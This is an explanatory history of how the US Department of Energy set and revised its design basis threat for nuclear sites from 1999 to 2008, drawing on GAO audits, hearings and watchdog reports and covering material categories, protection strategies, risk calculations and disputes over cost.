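# How the US Department of Energy replaced its design basis threat with the Graded Security Protection policy in 2008

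## How the department decides how much protection nuclear material needs

On 12 August 2008 the United States Department of Energy (DOE) replaced its design basis threat (DBT) with the Graded Security Protection policy (GSP). The DBT was the classified policy that defined the attack DOE's nuclear sites had to be able to defeat. At these laboratories and plants, DOE designs, builds and dismantles the country's nuclear warheads and holds large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The GSP lowered some requirements and tied protection more closely to the material at each site and the harm that losing it could cause. DOE defended the change as sounder risk management, while critics thought it had reduced the assumed threat to fit its budget. Judging between these views requires knowing how DOE uses a description of an attacker to decide what guards and barriers a site needs and how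 much to spend on them.

### The design basis threat

A design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the attackers that a site's defences must be able to defeat, covering their numbers, weapons, skills and aims. A site that can defeat them has met its obligation, even though stronger attackers might exist. The idea comes from engineering, where a design basis is the load that a structure has to bear, such as the flood a dam must hold back.

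The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publicly described the system in full in *Nuclear Security* (2004). The DBT of that time covered criminals, disgruntled employees, violent activists, spies and terrorist groups, which were generally the most demanding threat for a site to defend against. Planners also had to consider insiders, people with authorised and unescorted access, and routinely assumed that an insider would help the terrorists. DOE had traditionally based its estimates of the terrorists' numbers and abilities on the Postulated Threat, a classified assessment of likely attackers on US nuclear weapons sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency leads that assessment with the security organisations of several agencies, including DOE. The highest threat in DOE's 1999 DBT had the same number of terrorists as the 1998 Postulated Threat.

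DOE requires the companies that run its sites to have enough guards and equipment to defeat the specified group of attackers. Its officials told GAO that they expected any attack to be short and violent and to end before outside help could arrive, so enough guards to defeat the attackers must be on site at all times. The guards are a paramilitary force with automatic weapons, body armour and night vision equipment, and DOE supports them with layers of alarms, vehicle barriers, checkpoints and hardened vaults. If DOE increases the size of the specified group, a site may need more guards on each shift or barriers that delay intruders longer.

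DOE's weapons and cleanup sites expected to spend nearly $900 million on physical security in fiscal year 2004. At the weapons sites alone, the annual security budget roughly doubled in seven years, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014). It was about $360 million in fiscal year 2001 and reached its highest point, $728 million, in 2008. The auditors noted that DOE's tougher requirements after the September 2001 attacks had forced major investment in infrastructure and in larger, more capable guard forces.

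### Who writes the policy, who guards the sites, who inspects them

Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a semi-autonomous agency within DOE in 1999, after a series of security failures at the weapons laboratories. NNSA is responsible for seven sites, four of which held material in the highest protection category by 2014: Los Alamos in New Mexico, the Nevada National Security Site, the Pantex Plant in Texas and the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. In 2004, GAO found that such material was also held at former production sites that DOE's Office of Environmental Management was cleaning up, such as Hanford and Savannah River.

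According to GAO, contractors operate the sites and hire, train and equip the guards. DOE's contracting officers make security requirements binding by adding a document that lists them to each site's contract. *Physical Protection* (2005), a DOE manual in the set that accompanied the DBT order, required site protection to follow both the DBT and local threat guidance. If meeting one of the manual's requirements would take more than six months, or more money than was available, officials had to document the timetable, the resources needed and the vulnerability that the delay would create.

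In 2008 the Office of Health, Safety and Security (HSS) at DOE headquarters wrote the policy and also housed the department's independent security inspectors. Separate offices had handled policy and inspections in 2004. They were also separate under the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Planning* (2024), with the Office of Enterprise Assessments examining the sites and reporting to the Secretary of Energy while another office wrote the rules. Federal field offices surveyed each contractor every year, usually for about two weeks, and headquarters inspectors visited the sites with the most sensitive material roughly every 18 months.

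HSS could not set threat policy alone. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2011), an order from the years when the GSP was in force, made the head of HSS responsible for developing and updating the GSP. That official had to obtain approval through the offices of the under secretaries, one of whom heads NNSA, before the Deputy Secretary approved and issued the policy. The earlier DBT had gone through a similar process of comment and consensus. The officials who would have to find the money to defend against a larger attacking force therefore had a say in how large that force should be. They know the sites and have to carry out the policy, which is a good reason to consult them, but their involvement also means that cost can influence the assumed threat long before anyone draws up a budget.

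### Sorting the material

Special nuclear material is the legal term for plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, including highly enriched uranium, that can be used in nuclear weapons. DOE sorts it into four categories, from Category I, which needs the most protection, to Category IV, which needs the least.

The category depends on the quantity of material and its attractiveness, which is how readily someone could use the material, in its current form, to make a nuclear explosive. DOE grades attractiveness by letter, from A for a complete weapon to E for material too dilute or too heavily irradiated to be of much use to a thief. The table below gives the plutonium thresholds from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2005), the manual from the DBT years. DOE kept the same figures in the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), issued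 in August.

| Form of the plutonium | Attractiveness | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled weapons and test devices | A | any amount | – | – | – |
| Pure products, such as major components and recastable metal | B | 2 kg or more | 0.4 to 2 kg | 0.2 to 0.4 kg | under 0.2 kg |
| High-grade materials, such as oxides, nitrates and fuel elements | C | 6 kg or more | 2 to 6 kg | 0.4 to 2 kg | under 0.4 kg |
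| Low-grade materials, such as weak solutions and residues that need extensive reprocessing | D | – | 16 kg or more | 3 to 16 kg | under 3 kg |
| Highly irradiated forms and very weak solutions | E | – | – | – | any reportable amount |

The category of 3 kg of plutonium depends on its form. Recastable metal is at level B, where Category I starts at 2 kg, so 3 kg falls in Category I. Oxide, a powder, is at level C, where Category I starts at 6 kg, so 3 kg falls in Category II. These weights count only the plutonium; with its oxygen, the powder would weigh about 3.4 kg. The oxide is in a lower category because it would take a thief more work to make a weapon from it.

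Uranium follows the same pattern with higher numbers: Category I begins at 5 kg of uranium-235 in metal and at 20 kg in oxide.

Under a rule DOE calls roll-up, small amounts of nuclear material can add up to a higher category. Suppose a building holds 1.5 kg of plutonium as metal and 3 kg as oxide. Each lot alone is Category II. Under the DOE manual, the site counts level C plutonium, in this case the oxide, at one third of its weight. The oxide therefore counts as 1 kg, and the total is 2.5 kg. That is above the 2 kg threshold for metal, so the building becomes a Category I location unless a vulnerability assessment shows that nobody could credibly gather the lots together.

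The category affects which requirements a site must meet. Contractors at a Category I facility must evaluate whether they would detect the loss of a Category I quantity and review that evaluation every year. For Categories I and II, a site's access controls must detect the intrusion in at least 95 percent of tests. Moving or converting material can therefore save money while reducing what a thief could take. NNSA removed the last Category I material from Sandia National Laboratories in 2008 and from Lawrence Livermore in 2012, and consolidated it at other sites.

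The thresholds are still conventions. *Graded safeguards*, a 1994 paper from Los Alamos and DOE, described the official guidance on attractiveness as "necessarily general and sometimes based on arbitrary criteria". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear facilities, sets different thresholds. NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* puts 2 kg or more of plutonium in Category I regardless of chemical form, so the 3 kg of oxide that falls in Category II at DOE would be in Category I at an NRC licensee. NRC staff once described their scheme as based solely on quantity and isotopic composition, and offered a change to grading by attractiveness as one of two options.

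DOE's *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Material and Vital Equipment* (1988) already required grading by category, 20 years before the 2008 policy. DOE introduced the graded threat approach later, in the 2003 DBT. Under that approach, the size of the attacking force a site must plan for depends on what the site holds.

### Three protection strategies

The material's category indicates roughly how much protection it needs. A protection strategy sets the point by which guards must stop the attackers, which depends on what the attackers could do. GAO describes three strategies.

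Denial of access is the strictest protection strategy. It requires guards to stop attackers before they reach the material. DOE may require it where intruders could create an improvised nuclear device, a crude bomb made on the spot from material held at the site. Because the attackers could succeed without escaping, a plan to catch them as they leave would not work.

Denial of task applies to nuclear weapons and test devices that someone might try to steal. Attackers may reach the target, but guards must stop them before they complete a specific task, such as removing the weapon.

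Containment, which GAO calls containment with recapture, applies to the theft of nuclear material. The attackers may get hold of the material, but they must not leave the facility with it, and specially trained response teams must recover it as soon as possible. The defenders have more time because they are trying to prevent a bomb from being built later and somewhere else.

Changing strategy can be very expensive. In October 2001 the Secretary of Energy ordered all sites to plan for denial, and some that did not already practise it estimated that full denial of access would cost them between $30 million and $200 million. The sites also disagreed about what denial meant. Some NNSA sites took it to mean that no attacker would ever touch the material, others planned to interrupt attackers who already had it, and most of the cleanup sites had practised containment. DOE settled the definitions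 in the 2003 DBT. From then on, an "improvised nuclear device concern", an official finding that intruders might be able to cause a nuclear explosion with the material held at a site, could push that site into a stricter and more expensive strategy even if the assumed number of attackers stayed the same.

### From an attacker on paper to a risk rating

Analysts at each site use a vulnerability assessment to judge whether the site's defences would defeat the specified attacker. They start with a list of targets, each with its category and protection strategy. They take the attacker from the DBT, add what is known about local threats, and assume help from an insider. They then work out the ways this attacker might reach each target and look for those where the defences are weakest. Finally, they estimate whether the alarms would detect the intruders, how long the barriers would hold them, and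 whether the guards would arrive in time and win.

DOE makes that estimate using computer simulations of attacks and the judgement of experts, including members of US Special Forces. It also stages force-on-force exercises, mock attacks in which a site's guards fight a team playing the specified attacker. An exercise can expose failures that a simulation would not reveal, but it takes up a lot of guards' time. A security official at one NNSA site estimated that the testing ordered in October 2001 would have required as many as 30 full-scale exercises a year. Because the opposing team plays the attacker specified in the policy, a win shows only that the guards can beat that attacker.

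The analysts combine these results into a measure of how effective the defences are. The planning manual that the Department of Energy (2005) published alongside its other security manuals has an appendix on a "system performance effectiveness equation", with separate effectiveness tables for theft of material and for several kinds of sabotage. From effectiveness they go on to risk. In Order 470.1, a public order of the 1990s, the Department of Energy required planners to consider the nature of the threat, the vulnerability of the target and the consequences of a successful act. Security engineers usually write the relation as a product:

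Risk = P(attack) × (1 − P(effective)) × consequence

P(attack) is the likelihood of an attack, and P(effective) is the chance that the defences defeat it, so 1 − P(effective) is the chance that they fail. Consequence is a score for the harm that would follow. In the textbook version, P(effective) is the chance that guards interrupt the attackers in time multiplied by the chance that the guards then win the fight.

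DOE assigns classified numerical values to high, medium and low risk. According to GAO, these values come from an equation that compares a terrorist group's capabilities with the effectiveness of a site's guards and protective systems. GAO's description of the equation doesn't include the likelihood of an attack, which fits a common practice in the field of assuming an attack will happen by setting its likelihood to 1.

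An example shows how much a site's risk depends on the attacker. **The numbers are invented and unrelated to the classified values.** Assuming the attack is certain and the consequence is the worst possible, both score 1. A site passes if its risk is 0.20 or less. The guards at this site have a 0.95 chance of interrupting the attackers in time.

| Invented case | Chance that guards win the fight | P(effective) | Risk | Result |
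|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy assumes ten attackers | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | fails |
| Policy assumes ten attackers; site adds guards and barriers | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.19 | passes |
| Policy assumes six attackers; site changes nothing | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.14 | passes |

In the second row, spending has made the site harder to attack. The site in the third row gets an even better score, although only a document has changed and its guards would still lose to ten attackers as often as before.

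The third row may still be legitimate. If ten attackers was an exaggeration and six is the accurate estimate, the site was safe enough all along and the money would have been wasted. The equation cannot show which estimate is right, because the number of attackers is one of its assumptions. Only the intelligence behind that number can settle the question, and the public cannot see it.

Assuming a larger attacking force can also raise a site's calculated risk. After DOE did this in its 2003 DBT, GAO concluded that sites unable to meet the new standard for several years were probably at higher risk than under the old one. The sites' defences had not got worse, but DOE was now measuring them against a larger force.

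Each site records its risk assessment, and the risk that DOE and the contractor are willing to accept, in a classified Site Safeguards and Security Plan. DOE has historically tried to keep its most critical assets at low risk, and it may demand extra guards or a halt to some operations when the risk is higher. A September 2003 rule required sites to report any high risk to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary within 24 hours. Under a 2011 DOE order, only the Secretary could authorise a high-risk facility to keep operating, while an under secretary could authorise one at moderate risk. Assuming a smaller attacker can therefore save money and also lower a facility's assessed risk enough that the Secretary no longer has to decide whether it keeps operating.

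### What outsiders can see

The threat policies are secret. The public version of the DBT order of November 2005, the Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2005), is a single page with the title, the date and a contact for people entitled to a copy. The GSP has never been published. Its date and number, Order 470.3B, appear in a short Department of Energy notice about the secret order that later replaced it. That later order, the Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2016), has a secret version and a controlled unclassified version, and DOE posts neither on its public directives site. The Adversary Capabilities List, a companion document on the weapons, equipment and tactics that attackers may be assumed to have, is also classified, as are the values behind the risk ratings and the sites' own security plans.

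The public sources vary in reliability. DOE's unclassified orders and manuals are authoritative about categories, procedures and responsibilities, but they contain no attacker numbers. GAO's auditors read the classified documents but can publish only what they are allowed to, so readers learn that one threat was "significantly smaller" than another but not by how much. From May 2002 until May 2003, DOE refused to show the auditors its draft DBTs. DOE's Inspector General also publishes reports on the guard forces. Briefings occasionally reveal details, such as 2021 DOE slides mentioning that a revision of the threat order had added a scenario involving drones. The rest comes from congressional hearings, newspapers and watchdog groups, including most of the specific attacker numbers available to the public, which readers without a clearance cannot check against the orders.

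## The first graded threat policy, 2001 to 2003

DOE began to vary the size of the assumed attacking force by target in May 2003, five years before it issued the GSP. Under the DBT it adopted that month, a site with complete nuclear weapons had to prepare for a larger group of terrorists than a site that held only plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both groups were larger than the one in the previous policy. At most sites, though, the assumed force was still smaller than the intelligence community's estimate, and some DOE officials said its size reflected what the department could afford.

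### One attacker for every site

On 11 September 2001, DOE's sites were following a DBT that the department had issued in 1999 and expected to last five years. According to GAO's 2004 report, every site with Category I material had to defend against the same relatively small group of terrorists, whose size DOE had taken from the 1998 Postulated Threat. A plant that dismantled warheads therefore had to defend against the same group as a closed factory that stored surplus plutonium. The policy mentioned attack from the air but prescribed no measures against it. In April 1998, DOE's Office of Security had advised that scattering radioactive material from a site that met the baseline security requirements would not appeal to terrorists.

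Some sites were weak even by this standard. Glenn Podonsky, who led DOE's independent inspectors, told a House hearing in June 2003 that security budgets had fallen sharply in the mid-1990s, and that sites had cut their guard forces and put off replacing equipment (House Committee on Government Reform, *Emerging Threats*, 2003). He said reviews in about 1998 had shown that the cuts had gone too far at some sites, and that DOE was still rebuilding when the attacks came.

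The September 11 attacks pointed to larger groups of terrorists, larger vehicle bombs and a greater desire to cause mass casualties than the 1999 policy allowed for. DOE officials realised immediately afterwards that the policy was obsolete, but it remained the official standard until May 2003.

### Emergency measures and what they cost

Within hours of the attacks, sites went from their normal alert level to the level for a high terrorist threat. According to GAO, this added nearly 30 measures, including more vehicle inspections and badge checks, and more guards on duty with heavier weapons. Sites stayed at that level through October 2001, then dropped to an intermediate level that kept most of the measures. They went back up several times when the national warning level rose.

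Most of the extra cost was overtime. The sites' estimates of their unplanned spending ranged from $18,000 to nearly $200,000 a week each. At the April 2004 hearing where GAO presented its report, Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, put the cost at about $560,000 for each day of heightened alert, or $3.9 million a week. Ten sites spending the highest estimate would together have spent only about $2 million a week, so Brooks was probably counting costs that the sites had left out.

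DOE's Inspector General reported in June 2003 that guards' overtime had led to fatigue, problems keeping staff, less training and fewer force-on-force exercises. One site delayed buying weapons and ammunition for its guards because the alert was using up the money. Most sites had not done a vulnerability assessment of the new measures, so GAO concluded that DOE could not be sure the measures were making the sites more secure.

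In a classified directive on 3 October 2001, Secretary of Energy Spencer Abraham made a second and potentially far more expensive demand, that every site plan for denial of access. An existing DOE manual called for denial where unauthorised access would present an unacceptable risk. Sites never finished the work because they were confused about what the requirement meant and because full denial was estimated to cost $30 million to $200 million a site. The higher figure was more than a fifth of what DOE's weapons and cleanup sites together expected to spend on physical security in fiscal year 2004. Most of the exercises that the directive called for did not happen either, because the guards were already working so much overtime.

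Meanwhile, an NNSA task force listed more than 80 security improvements, from hiring guards to consolidating nuclear material, with a total cost of over $2 billion. So the officials who debated the new DBT probably expected that defending against a larger assumed attacking force would be expensive, although nobody had calculated the full cost.

### Why a new policy took 21 months

DOE wanted an up-to-date Postulated Threat before it settled on a new DBT. The intelligence community planned to finish one by April 2002 but did not release it until January 2003. DOE and Department of Defense officials told GAO that the analysts had other urgent work after the attacks. They also said the organisations involved had argued sharply over how large and capable future terrorist groups would be and how much it would cost to defend against them.

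James Noel, an assistant director at GAO, told the 2004 hearing that the intelligence community had debated whether to count the September 11 attackers as one group of 19 or 20 people or as four groups of four or five. Christopher Shays, the subcommittee's chairman, thought the question deserved about two minutes of debate, because the attack was obviously coordinated. It was coordinated, but each team had seized its own aircraft, so the attacks did not show how many people a terrorist organisation would send against a single guarded site.

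DOE produced a series of documents while it waited:

| Date | Document | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Joint policy statement with the Department of Defense | The two departments abandoned it in 2002 because neither wanted to act without the Postulated Threat |
| January 2002 | Interim guidance | Told sites to start planning for more attackers than in 1999 |
| May 2002 | First draft DBT | DOE labelled it an interim product |
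| August 2002 | Second draft | Introduced the graded threat approach |
| December 2002 | Third draft | – |
| April 2003 | Fourth draft | The first to consider the new Postulated Threat |
| 20 May 2003 | Final DBT | Replaced the 1999 policy |

DOE had therefore adopted grading in draft five months before the intelligence community released its assessment, so grading probably did not begin as a response to the final numbers. But DOE's security staff had helped prepare the Postulated Threat and may have known roughly what it would contain.

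The department's procedures added to the delay. DOE normally allowed 60 days for comments on a proposed policy and another 60 to resolve disagreements. The Office of Security sent each draft to headquarters programmes and field offices, which passed it to the contractors. Staff then compiled the comments, circulated them and often revised the text in response. Noel said this happened four or five times. The office's director of policy told GAO that DOE had worked as fast as its rules and the late Postulated Threat allowed. The auditors did not accept the late assessment as a full explanation, because DOE had been working on its own policy for most of the period. They thought the difficulty of reaching consensus was a key factor.

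Because of the delay, the cleanup sites kept basing their security plans on a threat that DOE knew was out of date, while NNSA largely stopped writing new plans until the new policy was ready. DOE's independent inspectors intended to test guards against a larger force than the 1999 policy specified, but did so only once before May 2003.

### Two sizes of attacker

The Deputy Secretary of Energy signed the new DBT on 20 May 2003. It described terrorists who were well armed, trained in small-unit tactics, and willing to die. DOE asked its sites to plan for thieves and now also for attackers who wanted to cause a nuclear explosion on site or release radioactive, chemical or biological material.

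The actual numbers are secret, but GAO compared them in words:

| Source of the number | Sites with weapons or test devices | Other sites with Category I material |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 DBT | A relatively small group | The same group |
| 2003 Postulated Threat | A range, from a small or medium-sized group to a larger force | The same range |
| 2003 DBT | A substantially larger group than at other sites, near the low end of the Postulated Threat's range | A group larger than in 1999 but significantly smaller than in the Postulated Threat |

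DOE justified the difference between its two numbers on the grounds that terrorists would find a finished weapon or test device more attractive than nuclear material. But its own inspectors objected that some material sites deserved the same protection as weapons sites. The lower tier included some sites that made weapons components and some that stored surplus plutonium.

The increase after September 11 raised the lower number from its 1999 level to about the same as the one in DOE's DBT of the early 1980s. DOE must therefore have reduced the force it expected these sites to defeat at some point between the early 1980s and 1999.

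DOE also replaced the October 2001 directive with explicit rules on where each protection strategy applied. Sites without complete weapons could rely on containment unless they had an improvised nuclear device concern. A team of weapons designers and security specialists would study each site, and the Secretary would decide which sites had this concern. Until then, some cleanup sites had received no information about whether they had it, because DOE tightly restricted knowledge of the subject.

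DOE based protection against sabotage on the harm an attack could do, and GAO questioned how DOE measured that harm. The test for radiological sabotage was based only on the acute doses that individuals would receive. Yet DOE had told Representative Edward Markey in March 2002 that a worst-case release at one NNSA site could spread plutonium over several hundred square miles and eventually cause thousands of cancer deaths. Few of those deaths would count under a test based on acute doses. For chemical sabotage, sites had to follow industry standards, but GAO had found a year earlier that no such standards existed.

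### DOE's reasons for going below the intelligence estimate

DOE's Office of Security gave GAO three reasons for assuming fewer attackers than the Postulated Threat at most sites.

DOE officials believed that the Postulated Threat applied only to sites that handled completed weapons and test devices. The auditors found that both the 1998 and 2003 editions also covered special nuclear material and didn't distinguish it from weapons. The 2003 edition defined a nuclear weapons site broadly enough to include every DOE site with Category I material. DOE had also applied the 1998 number to all of those sites in 1999, which counts against the officials' reading.

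They also argued that the higher numbers in the Postulated Threat described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while DOE wanted numbers for the greatest credible threat to sites inside the United States over the next five. Brooks said at the 2004 hearing that terrorists in the United States could not expect the government help, meaningful popular support or nearby supply bases that they might have overseas. GAO replied that the 1998 assessment had distinguished between threats at home and abroad, but that the intelligence community had dropped the distinction in 2003 because of the implications of the September 11 attacks.

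This is a real disagreement about terrorists, and the public evidence cannot resolve it because the judgements of DOE's experts are classified. Even if DOE was right, its argument does not fully explain the policy. Setting aside the worst case would justify planning for the low end of the Postulated Threat's range, which is roughly what DOE did at its weapons sites, but it went lower still at the other sites. Terrorists would find it just as hard to organise inside the United States for an attack on a weapons plant as for one on a plutonium store, so the gap between the two tiers depends on DOE's separate judgement about which targets they would prefer.

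Most sites told the auditors that they would need two to five years to meet the new DBT, given enough money, and some might not finish until fiscal year 2008. By then, the five-year period for which DOE had chosen the number would be almost over.

Finally, the officials said that the Postulated Threat was a reference guide that DOE did not have to follow rigidly. The Postulated Threat itself supported this view. It cautioned against using it as the only basis for security requirements and left decisions about risk to policy offices. GAO acknowledged the point but noted that DOE had traditionally based its DBT on the assessment. Noel told the 2004 hearing that the two had always matched one to one until 2003. DOE was entitled to choose a different number, but it still had to explain its choice.

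### The "funding basis threat"

Officials at all levels of DOE told GAO that concern over resources had played a large role in the 2003 policy. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against. Danielle Brian, executive director of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that works with sources inside government, made a similar charge at the June 2003 hearing (*Testimony of Danielle Brian, POGO's Executive Director on Inadequate Security*). She credited DOE with substantially raising the standard at sites with complete weapons, but called the standard for the other sites "wholly inadequate" and said DOE was deciding how much to spend and setting its requirements to match.

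DOE's leaders gave a different account. Brooks said in 2004 that somebody had no doubt worried about the cost, but that it had not driven the Secretary's decisions. Podonsky said that Abraham had increased the numbers in the draft he received, which surprised the department's security staff. Podonsky knew of no proof that money had determined the numbers, though he found it "inconceivable" that it had played no part. Noel said that GAO had never found anyone ordering a smaller threat to save a particular sum. In interviews with site officials, contractors and headquarters staff, the auditors had found broad worry about whether DOE could afford to defend against the threat under discussion.

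Abraham's intervention is good evidence that DOE did not simply choose the cheapest number available. Cost may still have had an effect, because the staff had already shaped the draft he was revising, and most sites still ended up below the intelligence estimate. If officials did fit the threat to the money, as the phrase "funding basis threat" implies, they were working from a rough sense of what they could get rather than an exact calculation. DOE had no official estimate of what the new DBT would cost, and its budgets for fiscal years 2003 and 2004 contained nothing for carrying it out. The first requests, for fiscal year 2005, totaled $134 million, and DOE officials considered the data behind them generally poor.

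The problem also predated the 2003 policy. GAO cited DOE's own analysis of how it had developed its earlier DBTs, which said that political and budgetary pressure, and an apparent wish to require fewer guards, seemed to have played a significant role in setting the numbers of terrorists. This is surprising if those numbers had always matched the Postulated Threat, but the pressure may already have affected the intelligence assessment. Noel said that participants from DOE and the Department of Defense had asked, while preparing the 2003 Postulated Threat, how big a threat they should postulate and what they could afford. Budgets may therefore also have influenced the assessment that the auditors used to judge DOE's policy.

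No one at the hearings thought that DOE could ignore cost. According to the House Committee on Government Reform, Podonsky pointed out in 2003 that a site could become so secure that it no longer functioned. The participants disagreed about where cost should enter the process. Noel wanted DOE to settle the threat first. If the department could not afford to defend against it, officials could then openly decide to accept some risk, which DOE's procedures already allowed. If DOE instead lowered the number of attackers it assumed, a site's assessed risk would fall and senior officials might never have to make that decision. Some DOE officials and one at the Department of Defense objected to the graded threat approach for a similar reason. They did not think DOE should account for differences between targets by changing the number of terrorists who might attack. Podonsky, by contrast, called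 the word "threat" in the DBT's name a misnomer, because the intelligence community described the threat and DOE then set a performance standard for its sites.

### From the new standard to a second look

The policy took effect slowly. The Deputy Secretary wrote in the covering memo that it applied immediately but that much of it would be carried out in fiscal years 2005 and 2006. Many sites took this to mean that inspectors would hold them only to the 1999 DBT until then. One NNSA site was preparing to start work with special nuclear material under security plans that did not meet even the 1999 DBT, and postponed the work after the inspectors objected. In September 2003 the Deputy Secretary ordered new and restarted operations to comply with the new policy immediately. DOE did not issue the accompanying Adversary Capabilities List until February 2004.

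By April 2004 Podonsky was in charge of both the policy office and the inspectors. He told the House subcommittee that he had orders to re-examine the DBT within 30 to 60 days, including whether its numbers should change. Brooks welcomed the review but expected it to confirm that grading was correct. According to GAO, the Secretary assigned the review jointly to NNSA, Podonsky's office and DOE's intelligence office. It led to a new secret order, the Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat Policy* (2004), dated 18 October. A member of the U.S. House of Representatives said at a later hearing that the order specified a significantly more capable attacker.

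## Raised in 2004, cut in 2005, and missed by several sites

In October 2004 DOE told its sites to prepare within four years for a much larger attacking force than the one in the 2003 DBT. Thirteen months later it reportedly reduced the size of that force for most sites. By the summer of 2008 several sites were exempt from the new standard or expected to meet it late, and the guards at one exempt site had performed badly even against the smaller 2003 force.

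GAO attributed the 2004 increase to its own recommendations that April, criticism from Congress, and a new review of the intelligence. DOE had also finished studying at which sites improvised nuclear devices were a concern. According to GAO, the study led the department to order immediate security improvements in April 2004 at sites with Category I material, which it later wrote into the new DBT. Sites therefore had to adopt stricter protection strategies as well as plan for more attackers.

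DOE had also decided that its usual policy process was too slow, so the Deputy Secretary issued the new DBT as a directive, without the rounds of comment that had helped to delay the 2003 policy. The revision took about six months, compared with 21 months for the previous one. Officials who would have to pay for the defences had less chance to argue beforehand for a smaller number of attackers, and much of the argument about money came afterwards.

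### What the sites would have needed

In July 2005 GAO reported on the five sites outside NNSA that held Category I material: Savannah River, Hanford, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and two neighbouring sites in Idaho that DOE had just merged. The auditors interviewed 105 of the roughly 1,040 guards at these sites. Of those interviewed, 65 rated their force's current readiness as high, but 74 were not at all confident that they could defeat the attackers in the 2004 DBT. GAO cautioned that the answers might not represent all the guards.

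The guards had practical reasons for doubt. A DOE review had found that the average guard took part in a force-on-force exercise only once every four to six years. Of the 84 interviewees who had taken part in one, 38 called it unrealistic, and some said safety rules had stopped them from running up stairwells or climbing fences. Two-thirds of the interviewees did not always have dependable radios. Every NNSA site with Category I material had armoured vehicles, but only one of these five sites did.

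Security officials estimated that the five sites might need an extra $384 million to $584 million over several years to meet the new standard. By comparison, DOE had requested just over $300 million for all security at those sites in fiscal year 2006.

DOE hoped to meet the standard with better guards, new technology and fewer places to defend. It proposed an "elite force" modelled on the military's Special Forces, possibly made up of federal employees instead of contractors. Officials expected this to take about five years and to bring its full benefit in fiscal year 2010, after the October 2008 deadline. Sensors that detected intruders farther away and weapons that guards could fire remotely might reduce the number of extra guards needed. But DOE requested only $14.5 million for its main security technology programme in 2006, after providing more than $20 million in 2004. GAO recommended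 a single plan, with funding, to coordinate these efforts. DOE accepted the recommendation but responded with a list of separate projects.

### The order of November 2005

DOE replaced the 2004 policy on 29 November 2005, four months after GAO's report. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2006), an investigation of two sites in Tennessee, disclosed the change the following October. POGO reported that Secretary of Energy Samuel Bodman had cut the number of attackers that most sites had to plan for by about 25 percent, including at sites with a high risk of an improvised nuclear device. He kept the 2004 level for Pantex, where DOE assembles and dismantles warheads, and for the office that transports weapons and nuclear material.

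POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a March 2008 report on Livermore, compared the three policies with the 19 attackers of September 11:

| Policy | Attackers a site had to defeat, according to POGO | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 DBT | Fewer than half of 19 | End of fiscal year 2006 |
| 2004 DBT | Close to 19 | October 2008 |
| 2005 DBT | About three-quarters of 19, except at Pantex and the transport office | End of fiscal year 2008 |

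These figures come from POGO's sources and omit the 2003 policy's higher number for sites with complete weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Post-9/11 Security Standards Not Being Met at Uranium Facility*, published in October 2006, also described a large increase followed by a cut. GAO publicly confirmed that the 2005 force was larger than the 2003 one but did not say how it compared with the 2004 force.

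POGO's own numbers don't support its description of the 2005 policy as a return to a posture "closer to the 2003 DBT". Three-quarters of 19 is about 14, which is at least as close to the 2004 figure as to the 2003 one. The description could still be right if DOE also relaxed its protection strategies or its assumptions about the attackers' weapons.

The order's public cover sheet gives no reason for the change. The closest thing to an official rationale comes from George Lobsenz, a reporter for the trade publication *The Energy Daily*. He wrote in 2008 that some DOE officials thought some DBTs were too strict because intelligence agencies had overstated or poorly understood the threat to particular sites, though he did not tie this view specifically to the 2005 decision. Podonsky told Congress in March 2008 that even the intelligence behind the 2005 policy was dated. Keeping the higher number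 for Pantex and the transport office fits DOE's 2003 argument that terrorists would find a finished weapon more attractive than material.

Critics called the new DBT the "Dollar-Based Threat". POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) attributed the phrase to unnamed people and argued that DOE had weakened the standard when it discovered how much it would cost to guard material scattered across the country. In its Livermore report, POGO stated as fact that DOE had concluded the 2004 policy was too expensive, citing an audit by DOE's Office of Inspector General, *The Department's Energy, Science, and Environment Sites' Implementation* (2006). The audit mentions the 2005 revision but gives no reason for it.

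The evidence about money is firmer for the period just after the order. In January 2006 Brooks, the head of NNSA, e-mailed his staff that the White House budget office had "denied funding" for security upgrades. According to the Los Angeles Times, he added that they could not tell Congress this, because they would be defending the administration's position, but that they must avoid misleading Congress. POGO published another line from that month: "We need to be clear that we won't meet the requirements." The e-mails show that a lack of money kept NNSA from meeting even the reduced standard. They do not show how DOE had chosen that standard two months earlier, although a department that expected to be refused funding would have had a reason to choose a lower one.

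### Did the policy change again in 2007?

DOE did not issue a new DBT in 2007, although GAO's description of the policy's history could suggest that it did. In a July 2007 briefing for a Senate subcommittee, GAO said that the DBT had "undergone substantial changes in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2007", according to POGO, which obtained a copy. But when GAO followed up on its 2004 recommendations, it listed revised DBTs in 2004 and 2005, and only updated implementation guidance in 2007. GAO also later wrote that the GSP had replaced the 2005 order, which means there was no other order between them. The 2007 guidance could still have changed what sites had to do, so "substantial changes" may have been accurate.

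### The 2008 deadline and the exceptions

Congress required DOE to submit plans for meeting the 2005 DBT, and only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could approve a delay, according to a *New York Times* story that The Tech (2007) reprinted. In 2006 DOE told Congress that six sites would meet the deadline, but GAO disagreed about one of them, Oak Ridge National Laboratory. American City and County's *Auditors Find Nuclear Site Security Upgrades Are Lagging*, a summary of the same story, reported that at least five of 11 sites were certain to be late, some by many years.

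DOE's Inspector General had found similar delays among the energy and science sites in December 2006. Only one of the four was on track, largely because it used technology that other sites had already tested and stored its material in fewer places. Another was waiting for unmanned aircraft and sensors that did not yet work as expected, and it did not think it would receive the money it had requested for 2007. The auditors did not name the sites, to avoid revealing their weaknesses.

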